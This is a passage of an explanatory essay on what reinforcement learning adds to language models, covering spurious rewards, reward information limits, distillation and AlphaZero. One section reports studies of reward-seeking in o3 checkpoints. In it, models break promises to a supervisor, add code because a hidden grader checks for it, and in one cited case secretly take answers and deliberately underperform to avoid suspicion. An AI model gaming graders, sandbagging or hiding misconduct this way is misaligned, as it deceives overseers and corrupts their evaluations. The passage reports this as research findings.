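| Nothing in particular (random reward) | 21.4 |
| The right format, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

The random reward produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Rewards that worked for Qwen models often produced no gain for other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

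One explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the pre-training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for matching a popular wrong answer. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that this study found substantial contamination of MATH-500 in Qwen's mathematics models and suggested that random rewards mainly reinforce memorized solutions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers inside the network that it associates with a switch from reasoning to recall. It treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. That criterion is weak, because a model that became more reliable without memorizing anything would show the same change.

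Contamination would also affect the earlier comparisons of coverage. A base model that has memorized an answer can produce it at large k without being able to work it out. This makes the base model look more capable and leaves less for reinforcement learning to add, which is one reason to give more weight to problems published after the model's training data ended.

Shao and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on GRPO's clipping. With a typical limit of 20%, one update can raise a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Random rewards raise and lower tokens' probabilities equally often, but the limit favours tokens that were already common. Qwen's mathematics models often reason by writing code without running it, and the frequency of this habit rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. If the habit led to correct answers 60% of the time and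 other approaches did so 20% of the time, an increase from 65% to 90% would raise accuracy from 46% to 56% without teaching the model any mathematics.

Chen, Li and colleagues dispute both accounts. They derive bounds on the effect of clipping and argue that it is too weak to act as a learning signal. In their analysis, clipping lowers the policy's entropy, making its output more predictable, which doesn't guarantee better answers. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which they say contamination alone cannot explain. Oertell and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, attribute reported gains from random rewards to algorithmic shortcuts and evaluation artifacts, and found that such rewards could make reasoning worse.

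More predictable output could still account for much of the gain on this benchmark. In Karan and Du's experiments, lowering the temperature alone raised the same model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points, close to the 21.4-point gain. The similarity is only suggestive because the two studies may have used different prompts and sampling settings, but it fits the idea that the model's most likely answers to these problems were already good.

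In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several surprising claims, including that one training example can match a full dataset and that the reward need not be very accurate. Many of these effects appeared only when the model was already well aligned with the task, as measured by its pass@k before training. On harder tasks, methods based on these claims failed to produce substantial learning, while standard reinforcement learning remained effective. Differences in initial alignment could therefore explain the conflicting results.

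A random reward is independent of the response, so it carries no information about which answers are right. Any genuine improvement under such a reward must come from abilities the model already had and that training drew out, which researchers call elicitation. This makes a random-reward run a useful control. In the MATH-500 experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did, so most of that gain is poor evidence that the model learned mathematics from the reward.

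Similar scores under correct and incorrect rewards don't show that correct rewards only elicit abilities the base model already has. Two runs can reach similar scores in different ways, particularly on a benchmark that the base model can nearly solve. There is also evidence that bad labels do harm in other settings. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that performance collapsed when random answers replaced the true ones, and that the gains shrank when another model's wrong answers replaced them.

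### Models that aim at the grader

A policy might exploit verifier errors one at a time, as in the arithmetic experiments, or it might learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this general strategy reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their study, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, used intermediate checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. These checkpoints had gone through reinforcement learning for capability but no safety training.

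Reward-seeking is hard to observe because, when the grader rewards the right behavior, a model that aims to please the grader acts the same as one that aims to do the task. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed about the grader by training two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents, written like ordinary text. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

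| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, sensitivity to the grader's preferences rose on average during training, although the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents instead contrasted two authorities other than the grader, sensitivity stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This suggests that the growth was not simply due to later checkpoints absorbing the documents better.

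Training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, specifically to cheat tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. These results come from a modified model and from checkpoints without safety training, so they don't measure how OpenAI's released systems behave.

A more accurate verifier would give a reward-seeking model fewer errors to exploit, but it wouldn't penalize reward-seeking itself, which earns full reward whenever the verifier is right. Reward-seeking also makes a rising score harder to interpret. In one transcript, an o3 checkpoint added irrelevant text-processing code to its solution because a hidden grading file checked for it. Tests that resemble the training verifier could count such a solution as progress. Before crediting reinforcement learning with a new skill, a researcher would need to recheck the solutions with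 a verifier that wasn't used in training and that the model cannot inspect. Even that may miss some cases. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

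## How much can one reward teach?

Even a verifier that never makes a mistake reveals very little if it only returns right or wrong. Information theory sets a ceiling on how much. An outcome with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits of information, so an expected outcome carries little and a surprising one carries a lot. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a success carries log₂(1/p) bits and a failure carries log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits. Weighting each by its probability gives the average information in one reward:

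H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate p | Bits in a success | Bits in a failure | Average bits per rollout, H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 0.0000014 | 0.000021 |

A thousand rollouts yield about 11 bits in total on a problem that the model solves 0.1% of the time, and up to 1,000 bits on a problem that it solves half the time. Each rollout yields at most one bit, whether it is 100 tokens long or 100,000.

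In next-token training, by contrast, every token comes with a target. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel illustrates the difference in *bits per sample* with the words "The sky is". If a model gives "blue" a probability of one in 100,000, seeing the word provides 16.6 bits. If the model instead had to guess the word and was told only whether it was right, it would gain about 0.0002 bits per guess and need about 100,000 guesses on average to find it.

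Patel plots log₂(1/p) for supervised learning against H(p) for reinforcement learning, and the second curve is higher when p exceeds 50%. The first curve is the surprise of one particular outcome and the second is an average over two, so their heights don't show which signal is more informative. The correct answer is always at least as informative as the reward, because anyone who knows the answer can work out whether a guess was right.

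### Why problems of middling difficulty teach most

H(p) is largest when the success rate p is 50%, and stays above half a bit between about 11% and 89%. GRPO's updates follow a similar pattern, because the standard deviation that scales them also peaks at 50%. A problem the model nearly always solves is as uninformative as one it nearly always fails. The last stage of training is therefore slow, because at a success rate of 99% each rollout provides only 0.08 bits about how to remove the remaining errors.

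Patel uses the same curve to explain why the order of problems matters more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, and why self-play works well in games. In self-play, the opponent is as strong as the player, so the chance of winning stays near 50% however much the player improves.

The formula counts bits but doesn't measure how useful they are, so problems with a 50% success rate aren't necessarily the best for teaching new abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training on rarely solved problems expanded coverage. These problems provided fewer bits per rollout than easier ones would have, but what the model learned from them carried over to harder problems.

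### Testing the ceiling with small adapters

John Schulman and colleagues derived a similar limit for policy gradients in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). The update from one rollout is the advantage multiplied by ∇ log π(y | x). The policy generates the rollout y without access to the reward function, so once the policy and the training history are fixed, the gradient term contains no further information about which responses earn rewards. Only the advantage does. Since multiplying it by something unrelated can't add information,

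information about the reward function in one update ≤ H(advantage) ≤ log₂ B,

where B is the number of values the advantage can take. With two possible values, the limit is one bit. GRPO's advantages depend on the whole group, but eight right-or-wrong rewards determine all eight of them, so the group still provides at most eight bits.

If reinforcement learning absorbs so little information, a small number of parameters should be enough to store it. Schulman and colleagues tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

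W′ = W + γBA

B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and γ is a constant. The rank is the number of columns in B. At rank 1, each addition is a single column multiplied by a single row, so Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters instead of 8 billion.

The researchers trained this model on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 rollouts each. At one bit per rollout, the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits of information. Training rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the parameters, on both MATH and grade-school problems. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base on harder problems, adapters of different ranks and full training had almost identical learning curves. Both methods led to longer reasoning with backtracking and self-checks.

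In supervised training, by contrast, low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, at a point that depended on their rank. Schulman and colleagues cite research in which networks stored about two bits per parameter, and they estimate that typical training text contains around one bit per token. By those figures, a rank-1 adapter can hold about 6 million bits. That is nearly 20 times what the MATH run could have supplied, but less than the roughly 10 million bits in a supervised dataset of 10 million tokens.

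The contrast between the two kinds of training supports the bit-counting argument, but the experiment isn't a strict test of the ceiling, because even the smallest adapter had far more capacity than the theory required. A small adapter would also suffice if training only made existing abilities more reliable. The result doesn't show how much of the available information the model absorbed, either. Schulman and colleagues note that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. An algorithm that also learned to predict what its environment does could extract more information from each attempt.

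### What Ord, Patel and Byrnes infer

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applies the same reasoning to the largest systems. He estimates that each token of text provides about 3 bits for most of pre-training. A reasoning rollout of more than 10,000 tokens provides at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token, which is at least 30,000 times less. For tasks in which an AI agent works independently for hours, he assumes around a million tokens per attempt, which widens the gap to on the order of a million times.

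Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much internet text has little value. He still thinks the difference matters, mainly for breadth. Pre-training improved models at thousands of things nobody had chosen as targets. He suggests that reinforcement learning provides enough information to greatly improve performance on the chosen tasks, but little for anything else. This is a hypothesis about what happens as training grows, and testing it would require measuring unrelated skills before and after reinforcement learning.

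Patel adds that each rollout provides little information for most of the process of training a model to competence. Scaling laws suggest that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes roughly the same computation. Going from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in ten therefore takes four roughly equal stages, and a reward provides a substantial fraction of a bit only near the end of the last one. He concludes that reinforcement learning naturally draws on abilities the pre-trained model already has, because without them it would have almost nothing to learn from.

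Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, counts differently but reaches a similar conclusion. He asks how much each stage of training raises the probability of completing a task. In his invented example, a model that produces random tokens succeeds with probability 10^−100. Imitating human text raises this to 0.1%, an improvement of 322 bits, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, which adds another 10 bits. He also points out that models' written reasoning is still mostly readable. Imitation would produce readable reasoning, but a reward for correct answers alone does not encourage it.

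Byrnes doesn't conclude that reinforcement learning is unimportant. A model that completes a task 90% of the time is useful in a way that one with a 0.1% success rate isn't. His calculation supports the claim that pre-training contributes most of what makes a solution possible, but the gain from reinforcement learning depends heavily on the task. If a solution has twenty steps and training raises the reliability of each from 10% to 95%, the probability of a complete solution rises from 10^−20 to 36%, an improvement of 65 bits, even though the model may have learned just one general habit that it uses at every step.

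### Why a few bits can go a long way

Rewards carry so little information that it is surprising a few dozen updates can transform a model's performance. Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation. Most of the information in text doesn't affect whether a task succeeds, such as the choice between two equally good phrases, whereas every bit of reward concerns the task. Next-token training can therefore supply far more information and still have the useful part outweighed by updates about everything else.

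Suppose a worked solution has 10,000 tokens carrying 3 bits each, but only ten yes-or-no decisions in it matter. The text then contains 30,000 bits, of which 10 are relevant. Grading an attempt right or wrong provides at most one bit. The text therefore has 30,000 times as much information as the grade, but only ten times as much relevant information. The relevant bits also aren't marked, so the model trains on the other 29,990 as well, and those updates can interfere with learning the 10 that matter.

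A reward has its own source of noise, because one bit for the whole attempt doesn't show which decisions earned it. Millidge acknowledges that the signal can vary a lot. He also assumes the reward is correctly specified, which excludes the verifier errors discussed earlier.

One piece of his evidence is weaker than it seems. He argues that if information per token were what mattered, fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts (rejection fine-tuning) should beat reinforcement learning, because it computes a loss on every token. In practice, it usually does worse. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so by the argument in *LoRA Without Regret*, the only new information is that the verifier accepted them. Both methods receive the same rewards but use them differently. For example, rejection fine-tuning discards failed rollouts, whereas GRPO learns from them.

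Millidge agrees with Ord and Patel that reinforcement learning has to start with a model that is already close to solving the task. A few precise bits can redirect such a model, but they can't teach a language from scratch. He thinks developers rely on mid-training to raise the initial success rate and reduce how much the model has to learn from the reward.

The ceiling also does not determine how much performance can improve. Suppose a model chooses at random between two methods for a whole class of problems, one of which always works while the other never does. A single bit is enough to identify the working method and raise the success rate from 50% to 100% on every problem in the class. Ten bits can identify one approach among about a thousand. The ceiling also rises with the number of rollouts in a training run. Schulman and colleagues count 5.3 million rollouts for DeepSeek-R1-Zero,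 a model trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first, so its ceiling was 5.3 million bits.

The derivation limits only what an update reveals about the reward function. When a model runs code or searches for documents, its rollouts also contain text it didn't write. Rewarding what the model writes afterwards can train some of that text's content into the parameters, and the one-bit limit doesn't cap how much.

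### Scores for individual steps

A finer score is the simplest way to provide more information. A program graded by how many of ten tests it passes can receive eleven scores, so its score carries up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. The partial credit in the Manufactoria experiment worked this way. A process reward scores every step, but theory suggests that this doesn't always make learning much faster still.

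Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, compared a learner that observes a reward after every step with one that sees only the total at the end. Their main result depends on coverability, C, which measures how well one fixed distribution over situations and actions can cover everything that the policies under consideration might do. C is the largest factor by which any of these policies visits a situation and action more often than the best such distribution does. If all the policies pass through similar situations, C is small. Unlike the coverage coefficient of Foster and colleagues, C doesn't depend on a particular base model.

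They give an algorithm that learns from totals alone. For tasks of T steps, it comes within ε of the best achievable reward after a number of rollouts of order

C d T³ / ε²,

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d measures the complexity of the functions the learner uses to model rewards and future success. The algorithm fits both kinds of function together, favours optimistic estimates that still fit the data, and then tests the resulting policy. In some rollouts it follows the new policy for only the first few steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy, which helps to separate the effects of early and late decisions. Learning the reward model on its own first can fail, because the learner may never visit the situations that would reveal its mistakes.

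If C is bounded, a learner given only outcomes needs at most polynomially more rollouts than one given a reward at every step. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by eight, whereas it squares the number of possibilities an exhaustive search would have to try.

Chen, Jia and colleagues also constructed a task in which learning from only the total reward takes exponentially more rollouts than learning from a reward after each step. The task has only two steps, and the learner already knows how actions lead from one situation to the next. The reward depends on d features through a generalized linear function, which is a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve. Existing algorithms need about d²/ε² rollouts when they receive a reward after each step, but any algorithm that receives only the total needs a number of rollouts that grows exponentially in d. The construction shows only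 that such tasks exist.

The favourable result is hard to apply directly to language models. A model's situation is all the text so far, so two responses that diverge never share a situation again. If the policies could write any text, C would be as large as the number of possible responses. C can be much smaller if the policies stay close to a good base model, so the result again depends on the training before reinforcement learning. The algorithm also requires an optimization that would be impractical for a large network. The theorem therefore shows that outcome rewards can contain enough information, while Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that token-by-token checks have an exponential advantage in a case where outcome rewards contain too little.

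### Learning from written feedback

Many environments produce more than a score. When a program fails, the environment may also return an error message, the line that caused the failure and the input on which it failed, but ordinary GRPO reduces all of this to a reward of zero.

Shi, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft and two universities developed a method that uses this text (*Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The model attempts a task and receives written feedback along with its reward. If the attempt did badly, the model writes a reflection on how to improve, then tries again with the reflection in its prompt. Reinforcement learning trains the model on both attempts and on the reflection, which gets the same reward as the second attempt. The trainer also fine-tunes the model to produce successful second attempts from the original task alone, so that it no longer needs the feedback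 or the reflection. Reflections that worked are stored in a memory, which the model can use when writing later ones.

The researchers tested the method on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and FrozenLake, in which a player crosses a grid without falling into holes. The model received a list of possible actions but no rules, and earned a reward only for completing the task. They also tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that required several searches. On Sokoban, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached an average reward of 0.87, compared with 0.06 for ordinary reinforcement learning, but Olmo-3-7B-Instruct reached only 0.20, compared with 0.04. The largest gains were 27 points on FrozenLake and 11 on HotpotQA.

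To make the comparison fair, Shi and colleagues gave ordinary training ten rollouts per task and their own method five first attempts and five second attempts. The reflections took extra computation, but the method also learned faster in wall-clock time. The pattern of gains fits the information argument. In the grid games, one correct sentence about what a symbol means helps on every later puzzle, while a zero reward reveals almost nothing about the rules. HotpotQA already gave partial credit, so written feedback added less.

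#### Using the model as its own teacher

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback without asking for a second attempt. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), computes the probability of every token in the original rollout twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with the feedback f added. Each possible next token then has its own advantage:

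advantage = log [π(token | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(token | x, earlier tokens)]

In one example, a user asks for a function that returns the numbers up to n, and the model writes a range that ends at n + 1. The feedback is "Don't include n." If the feedback lowers the probability of the "+ 1" from 60% to 6%, the "+ 1" gets an advantage of ln(0.1) = −2.3, while tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get an advantage near zero. GRPO would have penalized every token in the function equally. Recomputing the probabilities with the feedback takes much less time than generating another response.

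On 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated responses. The training reward used half of the tests and the final check used all of them, so this comparison mainly measures how quickly a model learns to solve a given set of problems. In separate experiments on science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% on held-out questions and GRPO averaged 66.6%.

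Those experiments had no written feedback. The trainer instead showed the model a successful rollout from the same group and used it to reassess the failed ones. Nothing came from outside except the rewards, so SDPO didn't have more information about the task than GRPO. It used the model's existing knowledge to decide which tokens deserved credit or blame. Hübotter and colleagues also varied what the programming model saw when it reassessed an attempt:

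| Added to the prompt | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Error message or test result | 39.9 |
| A correct rollout from the same group | 42.6 |
| Both | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 44.5 |

Runs that used only error messages did no better than GRPO's final 41.2%, although they were somewhat shorter. Most of the advantage came from combining error messages with correct solutions.

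Error messages matter most before the first success, when GRPO has nothing to learn from. Hübotter and colleagues selected programming problems that the base model solved in fewer than 3% of batches of 64 attempts, or less than about once in 2,100 attempts. The model then worked on a single problem and updated its parameters after each failure. It needed about a third as many attempts to find solutions as repeated sampling or a continuing conversation did.

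SDPO depends on the model's ability to identify its mistakes. Its advantage over GRPO shrank with smaller models, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Feedback doesn't always help larger models either. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) used SDPO with a 120-billion-parameter model to write fast programs for graphics processors. The model scored 26.3% when the prompt included feedback on compiler errors, correctness and speed, and 30.4% without that feedback. It did worse with feedback in all three runs, which would happen by chance one time in eight if feedback made no difference. The paper suggests that the error messages may repeat information a model of this size already has.

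### A teacher that scores every token

A stronger model can provide the detailed feedback when the student can't. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own rollouts, and a teacher model computes the probability it would have assigned to each token given the same preceding text. Each token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, as in supervised training, but in situations that its own mistakes lead to. A student that trains only on the teacher's solutions rarely sees how to recover from an error the teacher wouldn't make.

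*On-Policy Distillation* (Kevin Lu and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reproduces a comparison of compute use from the Qwen3 developers. In all three rows, the student model had first trained on a teacher's written solutions.

| Further training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 1,800 |

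Distillation reached a higher score with a tenth of the computing time, not counting the teacher's own training. In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues made the dependence on a teacher explicit by training Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then using the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computation overall.

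They interpret reinforcement learning as mainly a search for strategies. Once the search has found a good one, another model can learn it directly from the trained model without repeating the failed attempts. This saves work for anyone who already has such a teacher, but someone had to do the search first. Hübotter and colleagues make the same point about frontier training, which aims to exceed existing models and often has no stronger teacher to learn from.

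On-policy distillation also depends in part on what the base model can already do. The teacher scores only what the student writes, so a token that the student never generates gets no direct reinforcement. But the student only needs to produce good next steps often enough for the teacher to favour them, not a complete correct solution. When the student had none of the necessary facts, as with a company's internal documents, Lu and colleagues first taught them through ordinary next-token training. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a commentary on later research, reports that token-by-token scoring was surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

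Developers have nevertheless adopted the method widely, often to combine several specialists into one model. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialized teachers. The software vendor VESSL AI quotes DeepSeek's V4 report as saying that on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" a mixed reinforcement learning stage. This changes how the final model acquires the specialists' skills, but the specialists must still learn them first.

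## Can reward supply knowledge that no training data contained?

The rules of chess determine the result of perfect play from every position, even though nobody has the computing power to work it out for most of them. A program can therefore learn to play well from the rules alone, given enough computation and practice. The date of a battle, by contrast, can't be calculated, so a model can learn it only from a source that records it.

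Reward can in principle teach a model both facts, such as dates, and things that can be worked out from rules. A verifier can score a chess game or check a proof using only the rules, so the model can learn something that nobody knew before. Scoring an answer about a date requires the date itself, so although the fact may be new to the model, whoever built the verifier already had it and could have put it in the training text.

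### How AlphaZero learned from the rules

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without any human games. Training for each of the three games started with a neural network whose parameters were random. Given a position, the network produces a probability p for each move and a value v, which predicts the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

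Before each move in a training game, the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. The simulations favour moves that have a high probability under the network, have led to good positions so far and have had few visits. The share of visits that each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, π, from which the program picks its move. At the end of the game, the rules give the exact result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then minimizes

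(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Minimizing (z − v)² brings the predicted result closer to the actual one. Minimizing the sum over moves brings the network's probabilities closer to those of the search, and the term with c penalizes large parameters.

AlphaZero's search improves on the network's choices because it looks ahead. Suppose the network gives a strong but surprising move a probability of 2%. A few early simulations try the move and reach positions with high values, so later simulations return to it until it has, say, 60% of the visits. The network then trains towards 60%, and the next search starts from a better policy. While GRPO learns only from the final scores of the responses it samples, AlphaZero's search also provides a target for every legal move in every position, even in games the player loses, without needing a teacher.

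The network's values are meaningless at first, but a simulation that reaches the end of a game gets its score from the rules. The program can learn from these scores to recognize positions one move from checkmate, then positions that lead to those, and so on backwards.

Self-play also avoids the problem of rare successes, because the opponent is always as strong as the player. Go has no draws in this setting, so one side wins every game even when both move at random.

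AlphaZero could also generate games quickly. The chess version trained on 44 million games in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialized processors to generate them. If a game lasts 100 moves, counting both players, then at 800 simulations per move that makes about 3.5 trillion simulations. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, estimates that chess has 10^47 possible positions. AlphaZero can therefore have examined fewer than one in 10^34 of them, and it must have generalized to the rest.

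After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, which evaluated positions using features designed by people. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It searched about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so faster calculation doesn't explain the result.

### What it learned about chess

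McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside the network throughout one million training steps. They used probes, simple linear formulas fitted to predict a concept, such as king safety, from the network's internal activations. Many of the concept scores came from Stockfish, and the positions came from human games. When a probe predicts a concept much better from the trained network than from the raw board, the network has probably computed something closely related to that concept. They also tested which concepts best predicted the network's own evaluation, v.

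| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| From 16,000 | Material, the combined worth of each side's pieces, begins to affect the evaluation |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | Standard openings quickly replace a nearly even spread over all moves |
| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and the mobility of the pieces begin to affect the evaluation |
| After 128,000 | The worth of each type of piece settles near the conventional values |

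Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, compared versions of the program in sample games before he saw these measurements and described it learning in a similar order. The version at 16,000 training steps misjudged exchanges of pieces, while the one at 32,000 had a solid grasp of material. Later versions were better at judging which attacks on the king would succeed.

Probes measure correlation, so they can't establish that the network uses a concept when it chooses a move. They can also find only concepts that people have already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) therefore searched for concepts that human players might lack. They looked for directions in the network's activations that correspond to AlphaZero's plans. They kept a concept only if another program without it could learn it and use it in a task, and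 if it contained information that was present in the network's representation of AlphaZero's games but missing from its representation of human games.

After studying example positions, four top grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one position, most players would capture a pawn on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups its pieces on the other side, which Schut and colleagues describe as the only plan that keeps its advantage.

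Four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement could come from practice with this type of puzzle. The novelty filter also depends on which human games the researchers compared, so an idea that people know but seldom play could pass it. Even so, AlphaZero is clearer evidence that reward can create knowledge than any of the language-model experiments, because it had no base model trained on human games and so couldn't have been amplifying strategies learned from them.

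### Why the method doesn't carry over directly to language

As Yue and colleagues pointed out, language has more possible moves than games do, and this difference matters most for search. A typical chess position has only a few dozen legal moves, so AlphaZero can try each one many times in 800 simulations. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 800 simulations would cover less than 1% of the possible next tokens. A chess game of 100 moves with 25 options each has about 10^140 possible sequences, while a response of 1,000 tokens has 10^5,000.

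These totals exaggerate the difference, because most choices of wording don't affect whether an argument works. A search could also treat a whole step of reasoning as one move. But it would still need to judge unfinished arguments, which is harder than judging unfinished games. A chess position contains almost everything that matters for the rest of the game, and positions with similar features are common. Whether a half-written solution will work may depend on an error three pages earlier or on an idea that hasn't appeared yet.

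Language tasks also meet the other conditions only partly. The rules of chess determine the result of a game exactly, while an answer checker or test suite can make mistakes that a policy exploits. A fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't become harder as the model improves, so trainers have to imitate a well-matched opponent by choosing problems near the limit of the model's ability, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training was also smaller in scale than AlphaZero's, with 5.3 million rollouts compared with 44 million chess games, or about an eighth as many, and it didn't use tree search.

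A language model has to start from pre-training, because random text would almost never earn a reward. Chess history suggests what a model can lose by starting this way. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety in White's first moves as entropy, which is 4.32 bits if all 20 possible moves are equally common and zero if everyone plays the same move.

| Player | Entropy of the first move at the start | Entropy at the end |
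|---|---|---|
| People, from games before 1800 to the late twentieth century | 0.33 | 1.87 |
| AlphaZero, three training runs of one million steps | 4.32 | 2.76 to 3.02 |

Human chess players first favoured one opening move, advancing the king's pawn two squares, and took centuries to explore the alternatives, whereas AlphaZero started with every move and discarded the bad ones. It also adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it still considers some moves to which its network gives low probability. Adding similar noise to a language model's token probabilities would mostly produce nonsense.

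In two of four training runs, the program came to choose the Berlin defence about 90% of the time in the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Human players long considered this reply slightly worse than the usual one, until Kramnik popularized it at the highest level. A program first trained to imitate older games would have started with a low estimate of the Berlin defence and would probably have needed more games to discover its merits. Still, the other two runs settled on the traditional reply, and McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two replies.

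### Proofs as games

Mathematics is more like chess when a program can check every step. In the formal language Lean, a checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses this checker as its source of reward. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof learns to find such proofs with a method based on AlphaZero's.

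At each point in a proof, Lean can report what remains to be shown, which gives the program something like a position in a board game. A search can then try different next steps and go back when one doesn't lead to a proof. Lean rejects invalid steps, just as the rules of chess forbid illegal moves, but a valid step may still be useless, so the system has to learn from experience which steps make progress.

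Pre-training contributed in two ways. AlphaProof's prover started from a pre-trained language model, whereas AlphaZero's network started from random parameters. A translator based on Google's Gemini model also supplied the practice problems by turning about one million problems in ordinary language into formal statements, 80 million in total according to Nature Asia (2025). These statements came without proofs, so the system had to find the proofs itself. Even a bad translation can be useful, because the checker can still accurately determine whether a proof of the mistranslated statement is correct.

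For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to learn during the test. According to Particle News, it generates many variants of the problem and trains on them with reinforcement learning. Some variants will be easier than the original, so they can provide early successes when the original provides none, as a well-matched opponent does in chess.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the standard of a silver medallist. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest. The work took "several days of computation", according to the paper, as quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025).

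The problems were new and Lean checked the proofs, so memorized solutions and lucky answers can't explain this result. The proofs may still combine methods the pre-trained model had seen, so they are better evidence of new solutions than of new mathematical ideas. As with other strong systems, the score alone doesn't show how much of the success came from reinforcement learning. Nature Asia notes that Hubert and colleagues also report limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

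### Facts that no rule implies

Guessing an arbitrary fact with 100,000 equally likely answers takes about 100,000 attempts on average, the same as guessing the missing word in Patel's example. Even a learner that never repeated a wrong guess would need about 50,000, whereas one labelled example contains the answer.

A single success wouldn't make the answer reliable either. If each success raised the answer's probability by a fifth, the policy would need about 83,000 more guesses for its second success and 69,000 more for its third. Raising the probability to one in ten would take about 50 successes and 600,000 guesses in total.

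The policy would then have to start again for the next fact. A chess player who learns that a queen is worth more than a bishop can use that in every game, but knowing the date of one battle rarely helps with the date of another. Partial credit can shorten the search, but only by revealing more of the answer. If the verifier marked each digit of a five-digit number separately, the policy could work out the whole number from ten guesses (00000, 11111 and so on).

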